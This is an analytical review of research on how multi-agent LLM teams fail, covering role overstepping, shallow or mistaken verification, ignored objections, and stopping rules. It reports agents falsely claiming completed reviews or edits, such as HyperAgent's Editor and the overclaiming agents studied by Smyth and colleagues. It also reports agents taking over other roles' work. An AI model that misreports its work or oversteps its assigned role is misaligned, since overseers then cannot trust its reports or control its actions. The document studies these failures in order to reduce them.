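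Studies devoted to role drift report much higher rates. *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined ChatDev's CEO and product officer on 500 programming tasks. At least one of them overstepped its role in 46.4% of tasks with Qwen2.5-7B and 43.4% with Llama-3.1-8B. The measure relies on a marker that closes the discussion, the word INFO in angle brackets, and the results are sensitive to how that marker is written. Also accepting the word without its brackets raised Qwen's rate to 67.0%.

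Yang and colleagues instead had GPT-4o judge whether each agent's output included work from another role's description. They found overstepping in 42.67% of the 1,200 software requests that came with ChatDev when ChatDev ran on Qwen2.5-7B. Zhou and colleagues reported 81.33% with the same model on requests from the same collection, but the two groups clearly weren't counting the same thing. Yang and colleagues also found overstepping in 25.33% of cases for MetaGPT, but they ran it on Llama-3.1-8B, so the result is a poor comparison with ChatDev on Qwen.

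Zhou and colleagues also devised a score that needs no judge. They convert each role description and each agent's output into vectors, lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. If bᵢ is the vector for agent i's output and rⱼ the vector for role j, their similarity is

sᵢⱼ = cos(bᵢ, rⱼ)

A softmax function turns each agent's similarities into shares that add up to 1. Perfect adherence would give a share of 1 for the agent's own role and 0 for the others. M is the table of differences between the actual and the perfect shares, and the role clarity score is

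C = 1 / (1 + ‖M‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. A perfect team scores 1. Two agents whose output resembles both descriptions equally score 0.5, and the untrained teams scored 0.53 with Qwen and 0.50 with Llama. By this measure, the CEO and the product officer were barely distinguishable.

The clarity score is a poor guide to how often agents overstep their roles. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen on conversations in which no agent overstepped its role, its overstepping rate fell from 46.4% to 10.6%, but its clarity score stayed at about 0.52. Rewarding a high clarity score during training raised the score to 0.91 but reduced the overstepping rate only a little further, to 8.4%.

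### Whether drift does harm

In Yang and colleagues' ChatDev runs, tasks in which an agent overstepped its role scored about 21% lower on quality and took 86% longer. This is only a correlation. A difficult request could cause both the overstepping and the poor program, and longer runs give an agent more time to overstep.

Experiments that reduce overstepping are better evidence of whether it causes bad programs, and their results are mixed. On ChatDev's own requests, training by Zhou and colleagues cut Qwen's overstepping from 81% to 16%, but quality rose only from 0.677 to 0.691. With Llama, overstepping fell from 62% to zero and quality rose from 0.617 to 0.676. If overstepping were a main cause of bad programs, reducing it this much should have improved quality more.

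Yang and colleagues got larger gains by intervening inside the model. They recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, with and without the role prompt. The average difference gave them a direction v that represents the role. A small detector then estimated the probability p that the agent was overstepping, and they adjusted the activations h at every step of writing:

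h′ = h + αpv

Here α sets the overall strength. They compared this with other remedies on ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | Tasks with overstepping | Quality | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 42.67% | 0.755 | 341 |
| Examples of good and bad behaviour in the prompt | 25.92% | 0.813 | 294 |
| A judge that has bad responses rewritten | 15.25% | 0.811 | 461 |
| Adjustment at constant strength | 5.92% | 0.821 | 207 |
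| Adjustment scaled by the detector | 7.75% | 0.838 | 211 |

The judge, in effect a supervising agent, reduced overstepping more than the examples did, but quality was no better and the team took 57% longer. Constant adjustment produced the least overstepping but not the best programs, and it sometimes made agents write nonsense. Quality here is the average of the three measures that ChatDev multiplies together for its own quality score, so it too can fail to detect that a program gets a rule of chess wrong.

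An agent that leaves its role may sometimes help the task. In one ChatDev run, the user had asked for an app that presents facts about cultures, but the program only printed a greeting. The reviewer pointed out what was missing and then wrote an updated version of the code. Yang and colleagues count this as overstepping because the reviewer's instructions at that stage were to comment and suggest. But under its standing role prompt, which Cemri and colleagues reprint, the reviewer can help "fix bugs", and a user who wants a working app would be unlikely to object.

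A reviewer that writes the code ends up checking its own work. Drift seems to do harm mainly when it removes a check or keeps information from the agents that need it. The product officer's early ending removed a check, while the Navigator's workaround did harm only because the Navigator didn't share it.

Scores fell when Qian and colleagues removed the role descriptions from ChatDev's prompts. This supports using role prompts, but it doesn't show that every departure from an assigned role is harmful.

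*TeamBench* (2026) enforces its roles with permissions instead of relying on prompts. The Planner reads the full requirements but can't edit or run code. The Executor can edit and run code but sees only a brief. The Verifier reads the requirements and the Executor's evidence before giving a verdict. An agent can still fail to do its own job, but it can't take over another's. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalyses runs by six models on 28 TeamBench tasks. The pass rate was 11 to 14 percentage points lower without the Planner and 11 to 12 points lower without the Verifier.

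These losses may be due more to access to information than to roles. A single agent with the full requirements passed 31.1% of the tasks, compared with the team's 36.0%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.18). That comparison excludes failures caused only by a missing Verifier sign-off, which single agents often did not write.

*Agents that Matter* (2026) likewise reports that removing an agent lowered success in 91% of the cases tested. Removing the coder from teams solving programming problems caused a loss of up to 0.64 on the paper's measure of an agent's contribution, while optimizing the coder's prompt gained only 0.02 to 0.03. But removing an agent also removes its tools and its share of the computing. Swapping two agents' role prompts but not their tools would better isolate the effect of the roles.

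### Whether stronger models solve the problem

Drift in which agents do each other's work may largely disappear as models improve. A better model removed most of the role violations in ChatDev, and Yang and colleagues found that overstepping fell from 55.9% to 35.8% of tasks as model size rose from about 2.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Even a 14-billion-parameter model is small by the standards of 2026.

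Neglect of duty looks more persistent. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models a senior role and a set of documents from subordinates, which the researchers had written or altered in advance. They then changed one feature of the documents at a time to see whether the senior agent was doing its job.

In one task, agents decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper. They saw three vague reviews that argued against the conference's actual decision and one specific review that supported it, and they could also read the paper. Xie and colleagues measured how often the agents sided with the vague majority. In another task, agents wrote a parliamentary report from witness evidence. The researchers had attached two limitations, such as a small sample, to some of the claims in the evidence, and they measured how often the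 agents cited one of these claims without mentioning either limitation. The researchers repeated the tests with a prompt that spelled out the role's duties.

| Model | Sided with vague majority | With duties spelled out | Dropped both limitations | With duties spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% | 34% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 47% | 30% | 44% | 26% |
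| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50% | 36% | 45% | 33% |
| GLM-5.3 | 71% | 33% | 57% | 34% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 43% | 23% | 65% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 27% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38% | 29% | 48% | 29% |

An agent that sides with the majority may have read the paper and agreed rather than neglected its role, so Xie and colleagues had the models decide from the paper alone for comparison. On average, agents went against the real decision 17 percentage points more often with the vague reviews. The increase was zero for Claude Opus 5 and 47 points for GLM-5.3. Spelling out the duties removed the average increase, but it also reduced how often agents agreed with a majority that had argued well, from 99% to 91%.

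The figures for dropped limitations are less certain. Three people who labelled a sample of the reports put the rate anywhere from 14% to 85%, so the table is better for comparing models than for judging how often any one of them drops limitations.

The agents did much better when they could check a fact against a record. When they played judges in real Supreme Court cases, they repeated a lawyer's planted error about the case's history in only 2.9% of rulings, though some models may have remembered the cases. They pointed the error out in only 9% of rulings, or 25% when their duties were spelled out.

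Xie and colleagues argue that these results don't follow the order of the models' general capability. GLM-5.3 ranks third of the eight on a general capability index but last on their combined score. Their claim may be too strong, because the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are the top two in both, and most of the disagreement comes from GLM-5.3. The researchers acknowledge that eight models are too few to settle the question.

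A second senior agent added very little. An area chair agent recommended each conference decision and a program chair agent made it, and both could read the paper and all the reviews. When the vague reviews were in the majority, the program chair followed the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. When explicitly told to override recommendations based only on counting votes, it still followed the area chair's recommendation in 891 of 939 cases.

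## Ignored objections and mistaken approvals

In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, the program chair was supposed to check the area chair's recommendation and almost always repeated it. Verifier agents can also fail in other ways. Suppose ChatDev's programmer writes a chess game in which the bishop moves like a rook. The mistake can reach the user for any of four reasons:

- Nobody checks how the pieces move.
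- The check is too shallow. The tester starts the game, sees a board and reports that the program works.
- The verifier judges wrongly. The reviewer reads the code for the bishop and approves it.
- The verifier objects correctly, but nothing changes. The reviewer reports the mistake, and the bishop still moves like a rook in the finished game.

Ignored objections and mistaken approvals need different remedies. A longer list of things to test would help a tester that only looks at the board, but it wouldn't help a team that already has a correct report of the bug and ignores it. Giving the reviewer the power to block the program helps only if the reviewer judges the program correctly.

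### What the MAST labels cover

MAST has three failure modes for these four cases, and they overlap. "No or incomplete verification" (mode 3.2) fits a missing check and many shallow ones. Cemri and colleagues define "incorrect verification" (mode 3.3) broadly enough to include both inadequate checks and wrong verdicts, so an annotator could use either label for a shallow check. A correct objection that changes nothing falls under "ignored other agent's input" (mode 2.5).

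Mode 2.5 accounts for only 1.9% of the labels in the MAST collection, but this doesn't show that teams rarely ignore objections. The mode covers ignored input of any kind from any agent, such as a search result or a design suggestion, so some of the 1.9% may have nothing to do with verifiers. The figure is also a share of all labels, not of all objections, so if the verifiers in these runs seldom objected, the teams may have ignored most of the objections they received. To find out, someone would have to count the correct objections in the traces and see how many led to a change.

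Another problem is that many of the runs come from MathChat, where the solver's partner mostly runs code and doesn't act as a verifier. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) looked for runs in which one agent had failed to take account of what another knew or intended. Of the 423 runs with at least one inter-agent label, they excluded all 258 from MathChat because a partner that only executes code has no beliefs or intentions to misread, though they had examined just eight of these closely. The same problem applies to objections, since a run without a verifier can't contain a verifier's ignored objection, yet its labels still count towards the total.

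The counts for CodeLlama and Qwen, from 100 runs for each combination of model and framework, are more informative:

| Failure mode | ChatDev, CodeLlama-7b | ChatDev, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | MetaGPT, CodeLlama-7b | MetaGPT, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored other agent's input (2.5) | 42 | 2 | 40 | 12 |
| No or incomplete verification (3.2) | 67 | 16 | 55 | 51 |
| Incorrect verification (3.3) | 69 | 12 | 56 | 32 |

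With the better model, Qwen, agents ignored each other much less often in both frameworks. Missing or partial checks also became much rarer in ChatDev, but they still occurred in about half of MetaGPT runs. Cemri and colleagues saw a similar gap between the frameworks with GPT-4o, and suggest that ChatDev does better because it has separate phases for review and testing. If so, agents using a stronger model may ignore each other's messages less often without adding checks that the workflow doesn't require.

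### Missing and shallow checks

Some errors would have been easy to catch. In one MathChat run, the problem listed eight quiz scores, mentioned a forgotten ninth, and gave the average of all nine as 70. One agent counted ten quizzes and answered that the forgotten score was 130, when the correct answer is 60. A score of 130 would make the average about 78, but neither agent did this calculation.

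In another run, the problem was about a woman who bought an aquarium, rocks and coral, fish food and 20 fish, but it didn't give the price of the fish. The agent entered the number of fish as their cost, $20, and its program returned a total of $43. Running the code couldn't expose this mistake, because the program added the numbers correctly.

Verifiers in software teams often check only what is easy to check. Cemri and colleagues found that many looked at whether the code compiled or still contained "TODO" comments, even though their prompts asked for a thorough check. One of ChatDev's chess programs passed this kind of review because it compiled, but no agent had checked it against the rules of chess, and it had bugs that made it unusable.

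The tests MetaGPT wrote for its chess program were also weak. The tests for the knight, bishop, rook, queen and king each try a single move, such as the bishop from c1 to a3, and check that the program accepts it. None tries an illegal move. A program that accepted every move would pass all five tests, and so would one in which the bishop could also move like a rook. In the version that Cemri and colleagues print, the function that lists valid moves has rules only for pawns, followed by the comment "Add more piece logic here".

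"Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?" labels the ChatDev case as mode 3.2 and the MetaGPT case as mode 3.3, although in both cases the team checked the program, but not thoroughly enough. The boundary between the two modes is therefore unclear, and their combined share of 17.3% of labels is probably a better guide to how common poor checking is than either share alone.

Shallow checks can also go unnoticed because the answer happens to be right. Cemri and colleagues built a version of MathChat with a dedicated verifier. In one conversation they print, Sara needs another $170 and earns $10 each time she mows the lawn, so a solver agent answers that she must mow it 17 times. A coder agent, whose prompt tells it to work independently, writes a program and predicts that the result will be 17, "confirming" the solver's answer. The program rounds down, so if Sara needed $175, it would still give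 17 and leave her $5 short. The verifier approves the answer without mentioning the rounding.

### Checking by agents that work alone

Agents working alone also check their work poorly. In *CLI-Universe*, Hua, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied the failures of four leading models of early 2026 on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Each model worked alone and tried every task twice. GPT-5.4 then chose the main cause of each failed run from a list of nine failure modes, most of which closely match MAST's.

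Verification failures, which include stopping too early, were the largest group for all four models, at 47% to 60% of failed runs. In 36% of its failures, Claude Opus 4.6 ran a check that was too shallow to catch the problem, and in another 20% its check was missing or wrong. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the figures were 10% and 47%. GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were more like GPT-5.3-Codex. Hua and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.3-Codex tends to skip the check, but the percentages alone can't confirm this because their label combines missing checks with wrong ones.

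The figures also don't show that better models check less. The figures are shares of failures, so a model that rarely makes other mistakes will have mostly checking failures left. Hua and colleagues' own 32-billion-parameter model, which is much weaker, had only 27% of its failures in this group. It more often got stuck repeating a step. Assigning a single cause to each run is also uncertain, since experts often disagree about such causes.

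Even so, the results are a reason for caution about verifier agents, because a team that uses one of these models to check its work relies on a model whose own failures come largely from poor checking. A role prompt that demands a check may help if the model would otherwise skip it, but is less likely to help if the model already checks, but only superficially, as ChatDev's verifiers did.

### The painter problem

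Cemri and colleagues print a trace from Multi-Agent Peer Review, a system in which agents comment on each other's solutions. This system isn't one of the seven frameworks in the MAST collection. The problem was to find how much longer a painter needs to finish 12 rooms if each takes seven hours and he has already painted five. Seven rooms remain, so the answer is 49 hours. An agent worked this out, but then subtracted the 35 hours the painter had already worked and got 14.

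The agent then received another agent's solution and a request to examine the reasoning step by step. The other agent had multiplied 12 by 7 to get 84 hours, then subtracted 35 to get 49. The reviewing agent confirmed the 84 and the 35 but claimed to have found a calculation error. It said the calculation should have been 84 − 35 = 49, not 84 − (7 × 5) = 49, although these are the same calculation because 7 × 5 is 35.

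The agent then confirmed that the painter needed 49 more hours and rated its confidence in the review at 10 out of 10. In its final message, it wrote that it had considered "the correct solutions and feedback provided by the other agents", but it still answered 14.

Cemri and colleagues label the run as both ignored input and incorrect verification, and both labels fit. The agent wrongly objected to a correct calculation, but it also accepted the result of that calculation, which should have made it reconsider its own answer. The agent had been asked for feedback on the other agent's reasoning, but not to compare 49 with 14. A few lines of ordinary code could have compared the two numbers and shown that the agent couldn't endorse both, though not which was right.

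### How an objection gets lost

In the painter run, the agent that made the mistake also gave the final answer, so the correct solution could affect the outcome only if that agent accepted it. Similarly, if a programmer agent can end the review of its own code, the reviewer's objections can affect the result only if the programmer accepts them.

Cemri and colleagues tried to prevent ignored objections in ChatDev by having the team keep working until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the code satisfied all the reviews. The team then completed 13 of 32 tasks, compared with 8 for the original version. The difference could be due to chance, and the result doesn't show how many objections the original team had ignored.

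The revised version also limits the number of rounds to prevent endless loops, so the work can end while the reviewer still has an objection. In the original ChatDev, the limit of two code modifications that change nothing could easily end a review in which the programmer keeps returning the same faulty code. This is an inference from the design, since Cemri and colleagues don't print a trace of it happening.

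A summary can also drop an objection. Since ChatDev passes on only agreed solutions, the tester won't see the reviewer's doubts about the bishop unless those doubts changed the code. This too is an inference, but something similar happened in HyperAgent's matplotlib run. The Executor said that its test output was just an example, but the Planner then thanked it for running the test and assumed that the tests had passed. Either the warning never reached the Planner or the Planner ignored it.

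An agent can also agree in words and leave the work unchanged. In the painter run, the agent endorsed 49 hours but answered 14. In another HyperAgent run, the team was repairing Flask, a framework for building web applications. The Editor reported that it had changed a function, but the team learned that the change was missing when the Executor's test failed. The Editor was following a request, not answering an objection, but a reviewer that relied on its report would have made the same mistake as one that accepted a programmer's promise to fix a bug.

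### Ignored corrections in debates

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted ignored corrections and similar failures in a large collection of debates. Most debates began with three, five or seven agents answering a question independently. The agents then read each other's answers, explanations and confidence scores, and could change their own answers. The debate ended when they agreed. If they still disagreed after five rounds, a moderator chose the answer. Some teams instead had a supervisor that asked questions during the debate and made the final decision when necessary.

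The questions came from eight datasets covering finance, medicine, ethics, programming and other subjects. All the agents used open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models ranged from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B and included versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma. None was a frontier model of late 2026.

Of 7,300 attempts, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. The study covers the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round. Language models did the labelling, and in a sample of 200 debates their detailed labels agreed fairly well with those of human annotators, with an F1 score of 0.84 (1 would be perfect). A debate could have several labels:

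| What went wrong | Share of failed debates |
|---|---|
| Agents kept a wrong framing after a correction or competing view appeared | 62.1% |
| Agents agreed too early or followed the majority without checking the answer | 59.6% |
| Agents noticed a disagreement but didn't resolve it correctly | 19.7% |
| Agents didn't use a correction, warning or test result | 15.4% |
| Agents made a superficial fix without checking whether it worked | 6.9% |
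| The final selection was wrong despite useful signals from the agents | 6.8% |

The 62.1% includes 697 debates (21.7% of all those studied) in which agents ignored a correction or adopted it too weakly to change the outcome. The last two rows show that, at least in debates, objections can get lost when fixes are only cosmetic or when the agents' views are combined into one answer.

Pitre and colleagues also report that 94.9% of failed debates had some failure of recovery or correction. The figure is high largely because their definition covers any group that fails to detect an error, repair it or keep the better-supported answer, which describes almost every debate that ends with a wrong answer.

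A comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful. Agents agreed too early in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones from the same six datasets, while reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both. The true difference in early agreement is probably smaller, because the prompt for labelling failures was worded as if something had gone wrong, while the prompt for labelling successes didn't reveal the outcome.

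Agents later ignored a correction in 16.5% of debates where they had agreed too early, about 1.6 times the rate in comparable debates without early agreement. This may be because agents treat agreement as evidence that they are right. But difficult questions could also cause both problems, and Pitre and colleagues don't claim that one causes the other.

Changing the number of agents, giving them roles or adding a supervisor made no statistically detectable difference to how often teams ignored corrections. Access to evidence made a much larger difference to whether teams succeeded. On two sets of questions that require several facts, giving agents relevant documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Part of this gain must come from better first answers, but documents also let agents settle disagreements by looking something up. Without them, agents have to rely on arguments, how many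 agents hold each view, and how confident they seem. Confidence was a poor guide. On a 100-point scale, it rose by 10.5 points on average in debates that ended with a wrong answer and by 5.5 points in those that ended with a correct one.

Agents with the correct answer often failed to persuade the rest. When only a minority started with the correct answer, groups of three ended with it in about 41% of cases and groups of seven in about 12%. One agent may find it harder to change the outcome in a larger group. But a larger group is also more likely to include an agent that guessed correctly and may not have a good argument, especially on the ethics questions, which have only two possible answers.

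Pitre and colleagues caution that their debates don't fully represent software teams, which work through files and tools over longer periods. In a debate, an agent that disagrees can also usually offer its own answer for the others to adopt, whereas a code reviewer often has only an objection, and somebody else has to fix the program. Software teams might therefore ignore corrections more often than these debates suggest, though a failed test may be harder to dismiss than another agent's opinion.

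### When the objection is wrong

A team that acted on every objection would also act on the wrong ones. In the painter run, the agent with the wrong answer criticised a correct calculation. Following its advice would have done no harm, because the correction it proposed was the same calculation. If the review had contained a different mistake, the other agent could have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

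Pitre and colleagues' results imply that when most agents in a debate started with the correct answer, the group ended with a wrong one about 9% of the time. When most started with a wrong answer, the group ended with the correct one about 34% of the time. Overall, changes from wrong to right were nearly six times as common as changes from right to wrong.

The ethics questions showed the opposite pattern. In 12.25% of those debates a correct majority ended with a wrong answer, and in only 3.25% a wrong majority ended with the correct one. Agents debating ethics questions have no calculation to repeat or document to consult, which may make a bad argument harder to refute.

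These figures don't isolate the effect of wrong objections, because a moderator can choose badly and agents can change their minds for other reasons. Pitre and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, which found that debate can lower accuracy when agents abandon correct answers after reading their peers' responses.

The conference experiment by Xie and colleagues tests this more directly. The vague reviews were in effect weak objections to the conference's actual decision, and they swayed some of the senior agents. The prompt that helped agents resist these reviews also made them less willing to follow a majority that had argued well, so protecting an agent from being misled can also make it harder to correct.

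Even correct work can fail a test. Hua and colleagues had agents write tests for 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 and compared them with the official tests and solutions. The official solutions passed the new tests on 91% of the tasks sampled. On the other 9%, a worker agent trying to pass the new tests would have had to change a solution that the benchmark accepts. Some of these tests may have been based on a different but reasonable reading of the instructions, and the worker could not easily have distinguished that from an error.

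An objection is therefore more useful when the worker can check it. For example, a reviewer of the chess game could report a position in which the program accepts an illegal bishop move. The programmer could then try the move and either reproduce the fault or show that the move is legal.

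## Stopping too early and failing to stop

If the programmer and reviewer stop before the bishop moves correctly, the user gets a faulty chess game. Continuing after the game is finished wastes computing time and may damage code that already works.

MAST has one failure mode for stopping too early and another for failing to stop. Premature termination (mode 3.1) means ending a conversation or task before the agents have exchanged the information they need or met the goal. "Unaware of termination conditions" (mode 1.5) means that agents don't recognise that they should stop when the work is finished or can't be finished. Mode 1.5 is about twice as common as mode 3.1 in the MAST collection.

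Both faults depend on the team's stopping rule, which sets who may end the run, on what evidence, and after how many rounds. The team stops too early if the rule is too easy to satisfy and works for too long if it is too hard. Better evidence can reduce both errors. A programmer agent that has to announce "finished" may do so too soon or forget to do it at all. A test that tries legal and illegal bishop moves in a chess program gives the team a better reason to continue or stop.

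The same model can also make both mistakes, even without a team. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench*, applied MAST to 310 runs by an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems. For the model Kimi-K2, they report increases of 46% in premature termination and 43% in failure to recognise when to stop, apparently comparing failed runs with successful ones. Kimi-K2 often quit just before solving the problem or got stuck in loops. Telling such an agent to be more persistent might therefore make it quit early less often but fail to stop more often.

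### An edit to Flask that never happened

One part of a job can end too early, as happened when HyperAgent tried to repair Flask. In the trace that Cemri and colleagues published, the Editor reported an edit it hadn't made, and the Executor's failed test revealed that the edit was missing.

The Editor could end its part of the repair by reporting that it was done. If the Planner had accepted that report as evidence that the whole repair was complete, the user would have received Flask with the bug still in it. The test prevented this because its result depended on the code, not on the Editor's description of it.

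A failed test can mean either that an agent made the wrong edit or that it made none. Comparing the file before and after the Editor's turn would have shown directly that nothing had changed. That comparison can't show whether an edit fixes the bug, so a team would benefit from both checks. Neither check helps if the Planner misreads the result, as it seems to have done in the matplotlib run.

### A problem without an answer

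In one run on AG2, the toolkit behind MathChat, the agents failed to stop. The mathematics problem lacked data they needed to answer it, and further rounds couldn't supply that data, but the proxy agent, which stands in for the user, kept telling the solver to "Continue".

A solver in this position can end the exchange by making up a number, as the agent in the aquarium problem in effect did with the price of the fish. The user then got a wrong total, which is arguably worse than a loop, because a loop at least shows that something has gone wrong.

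Cemri and colleagues wrote a prompt that lets agents declare a problem unsolvable. This allows agents to stop when a problem has no solution, but they could also use it to give up on one that is merely difficult. Requiring the agent to name the missing fact, such as a price that the problem doesn't give, would make the claim easier to check.

Other taxonomies would label this run differently. Bi and colleagues use "termination miss" only when an agent keeps working after producing its final answer. They use "step loop" when a group of steps repeats the previous group without progress. The "Continue" run fits "step loop" better because the team had no final answer to recognise.

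They also define premature termination unusually, by comparing the last output with whatever the instructions require at the end, including labels such as "Confidence". An agent that solved the problem but left out its confidence score could count as having stopped too early. Counts based on these definitions aren't interchangeable with MAST's.

### Opposite faults in ChatDev and MetaGPT

Both faults appear in the runs that Cemri and colleagues made with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but almost never in the same framework. Their automated annotator marked this many of the 100 runs in each:

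| Failure mode | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of termination conditions (1.5) | 94 | 3 |
| Premature termination (3.1) | 1 | 47 |

Chance can't explain differences this large. The design of the two frameworks offers a plausible explanation, though the counts don't test it.

ChatDev's agents work in conversations, and an agent normally has to write an exact marker to end one. If the programmer finishes the game but leaves out the marker, the conversation continues until the code stops changing or the agents reach the round limit. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, agents running on a smaller Qwen model left the angle brackets off another of ChatDev's closing markers in at least a fifth of tasks. The reviewer's prompt may also prolong the work, because an agent told to propose improvements can nearly always think of one.

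MetaGPT's agents instead hand over documents and code. An agent's turn ends when it delivers its part, so there is no discussion to close and less opportunity to go on for too long. But delivering a file is weak evidence that the file is complete. An agent could hand over the chess program whose function for listing valid moves covered only pawns just as it would hand over a finished one.

The annotator may also have counted one behaviour twice. It marked step repetition in 96 of the 100 ChatDev runs, so at least 90 runs had both that label and the label for failing to recognise the end of the task. A run in which the reviewer and programmer go over finished code again could easily receive both.

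ChatDev's design can't be the whole explanation, either. The annotator marked a missed ending only twice in the 30 ChatDev runs that Cemri and colleagues sorted into successes and failures. Those runs probably used GPT-4o or Claude 3, so Qwen may have had particular trouble with ChatDev's way of ending a conversation.

A controlled experiment would change only the stopping rule and keep the model, tasks, roles and tools the same. ChatDev's programmer and reviewer could stop when the programmer writes the marker, when the reviewer approves, or when the program passes a set of tests. Researchers would run a separate, hidden set of tests after every round and count any rounds after the first correct version as unnecessary. To identify early stops, they could let the team continue past the point where it chose to stop and see whether it then produced a correct program. A second experiment would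 keep the stopping rule the same and have the agents exchange documents instead of conversing.

### Why the AppWorld team stopped early

A team with a manager can still stop too early. Cemri and colleagues found that their supervisor-led AppWorld team often did. They suggest that the star-shaped arrangement and the lack of a predefined workflow made it less obvious when to stop. The collection contains only 30 runs by this team, so the exact rate is uncertain.

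Suppose a user wants to give five stars to every song in their Spotify playlists, and the Spotify agent rates the songs in the first ten playlists and reports that it has finished. The supervisor knows what the user wants but doesn't have Spotify's documentation, so it may not know that the app returns playlists ten at a time. The Spotify agent has the documentation but may have received only a vague instruction to rate the songs. Each could reasonably think that the work is complete. In a fixed workflow, a designer could add a step that fetches all the playlists and another that checks for unrated songs, but without one the supervisor has to think of both steps itself.

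Agents working alone in AppWorld have a similar problem. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 1,879 failed runs in which an agent had recorded either success or failure at the end, and found that it had recorded success in 75.8% of them. The models were old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, but the result suggests the supervisor wasn't the only reason the AppWorld team stopped early. Splitting up the task may have added to a tendency the models already had.

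In many of the false successes, the agent read information from the apps, changed nothing, and then claimed to have finished. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made 23 calls to the apps on average, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. On the hardest tasks, the agents that falsely claimed success had made more calls, 51 compared with 34. An agent may therefore stop too early after hardly trying or after a long, unsuccessful search.

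### False reports of completion

Stopping early does less harm if the agent admits it, because a manager can then assign the remaining work. *MCAIR* (2026) separates the two questions with a pair of yes-or-no judgements. φ_exec is 1 if the agent completed the task and φ_report is 1 if its final report claims that it did; otherwise they are 0. A false completion report is a case where

φ_report > φ_exec

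In the opposite case, φ_report < φ_exec, the agent has finished but doesn't report it. A manager waiting for that report could keep the team working for no reason.

Recent models still make many false claims. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service or a set of mathematical proofs. They tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in 1,140 runs. Each model's context had room for all the files. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's context.

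Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted the gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

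These rates don't apply to agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios and made them demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mostly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model look worse.

They then tested whether delegation helped. In another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, they either required the main agent to use subagents or prohibited it. Delegation increased the share of reviews that covered every file. Among the incomplete reviews, however, misleading reports became more common with the Claude models and remained at or near 100% with the GPT models.

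The comparison is imperfect because delegation changed which reviews were incomplete as well as how the agents reported them. Delegation can also lead to a false report if the main agent accepts a subagent's untrue claim to have read all its files, much as HyperAgent's Planner might have accepted what the Editor reported. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, which says the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

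An agent may make fewer false claims when someone else can check its work and contradict it. Advani also analysed runs in which agents handled customer-service requests. In the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records, it claimed to have completed an action in 45% to 48% of failures. It did so in only 3% of failures in the telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could also check the result, such as whether a phone worked. Advani cautions that telecom was the only domain of this kind, so something else about its tasks could explain the difference.

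### How different stopping rules go wrong

Every common stopping rule can produce both faults, though in different ways:

| Rule | Why the team may stop too early | Why it may continue too long |
|---|---|---|
| An agent writes a signal phrase | The agent writes it before the work is complete | The agent finishes but omits or misspells it |
| A superior consents | The manager believes a worker's false report | The manager doesn't know that nothing is left to do |
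| A verifier approves | The verifier misses an error | The verifier keeps making mistaken objections |
| The work passes an external test | The test covers too little | The test is wrong, or the task is impossible |
| The team reaches a round or cost limit | The team needed more time | The team finishes early but uses the remaining rounds |

A signal phrase is easy to program, but the phrase alone doesn't show that the work is complete. Advani had to exclude two of AppWorld's four agent designs from the analysis because they recorded success whenever they ended a run, regardless of the outcome.

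Cemri and colleagues revised ChatDev so that a junior agent, such as the product officer, could not end a discussion without a superior's consent. This rule works best if the superior can inspect the result. If the superior can only read the worker's report, the worker still in effect decides when to stop.

In their revised version of MathChat, Cemri and colleagues instead gave this power to the verifier. The danger here is that a verifier gets a new chance to make a mistake every time it looks at faulty work. Let a be its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that it approves. If a program remains wrong for n rounds and each judgement is independent, the chance that the verifier approves it at some point is

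1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

Suppose a verifier has a 20% chance of wrongly accepting a faulty program in each round, a rate invented for illustration. If its judgements are independent, the chance that it accepts the program at least once is 67% after five rounds and 89% after ten. Real judgements of the same program are unlikely to be independent, and if the verifier makes the same judgement every time, more rounds don't raise the chance of a wrong acceptance. But a team that works until its verifier accepts the program may only be giving the verifier more chances to make a mistake. The extra rounds help only if the programmer uses them to fix the program.

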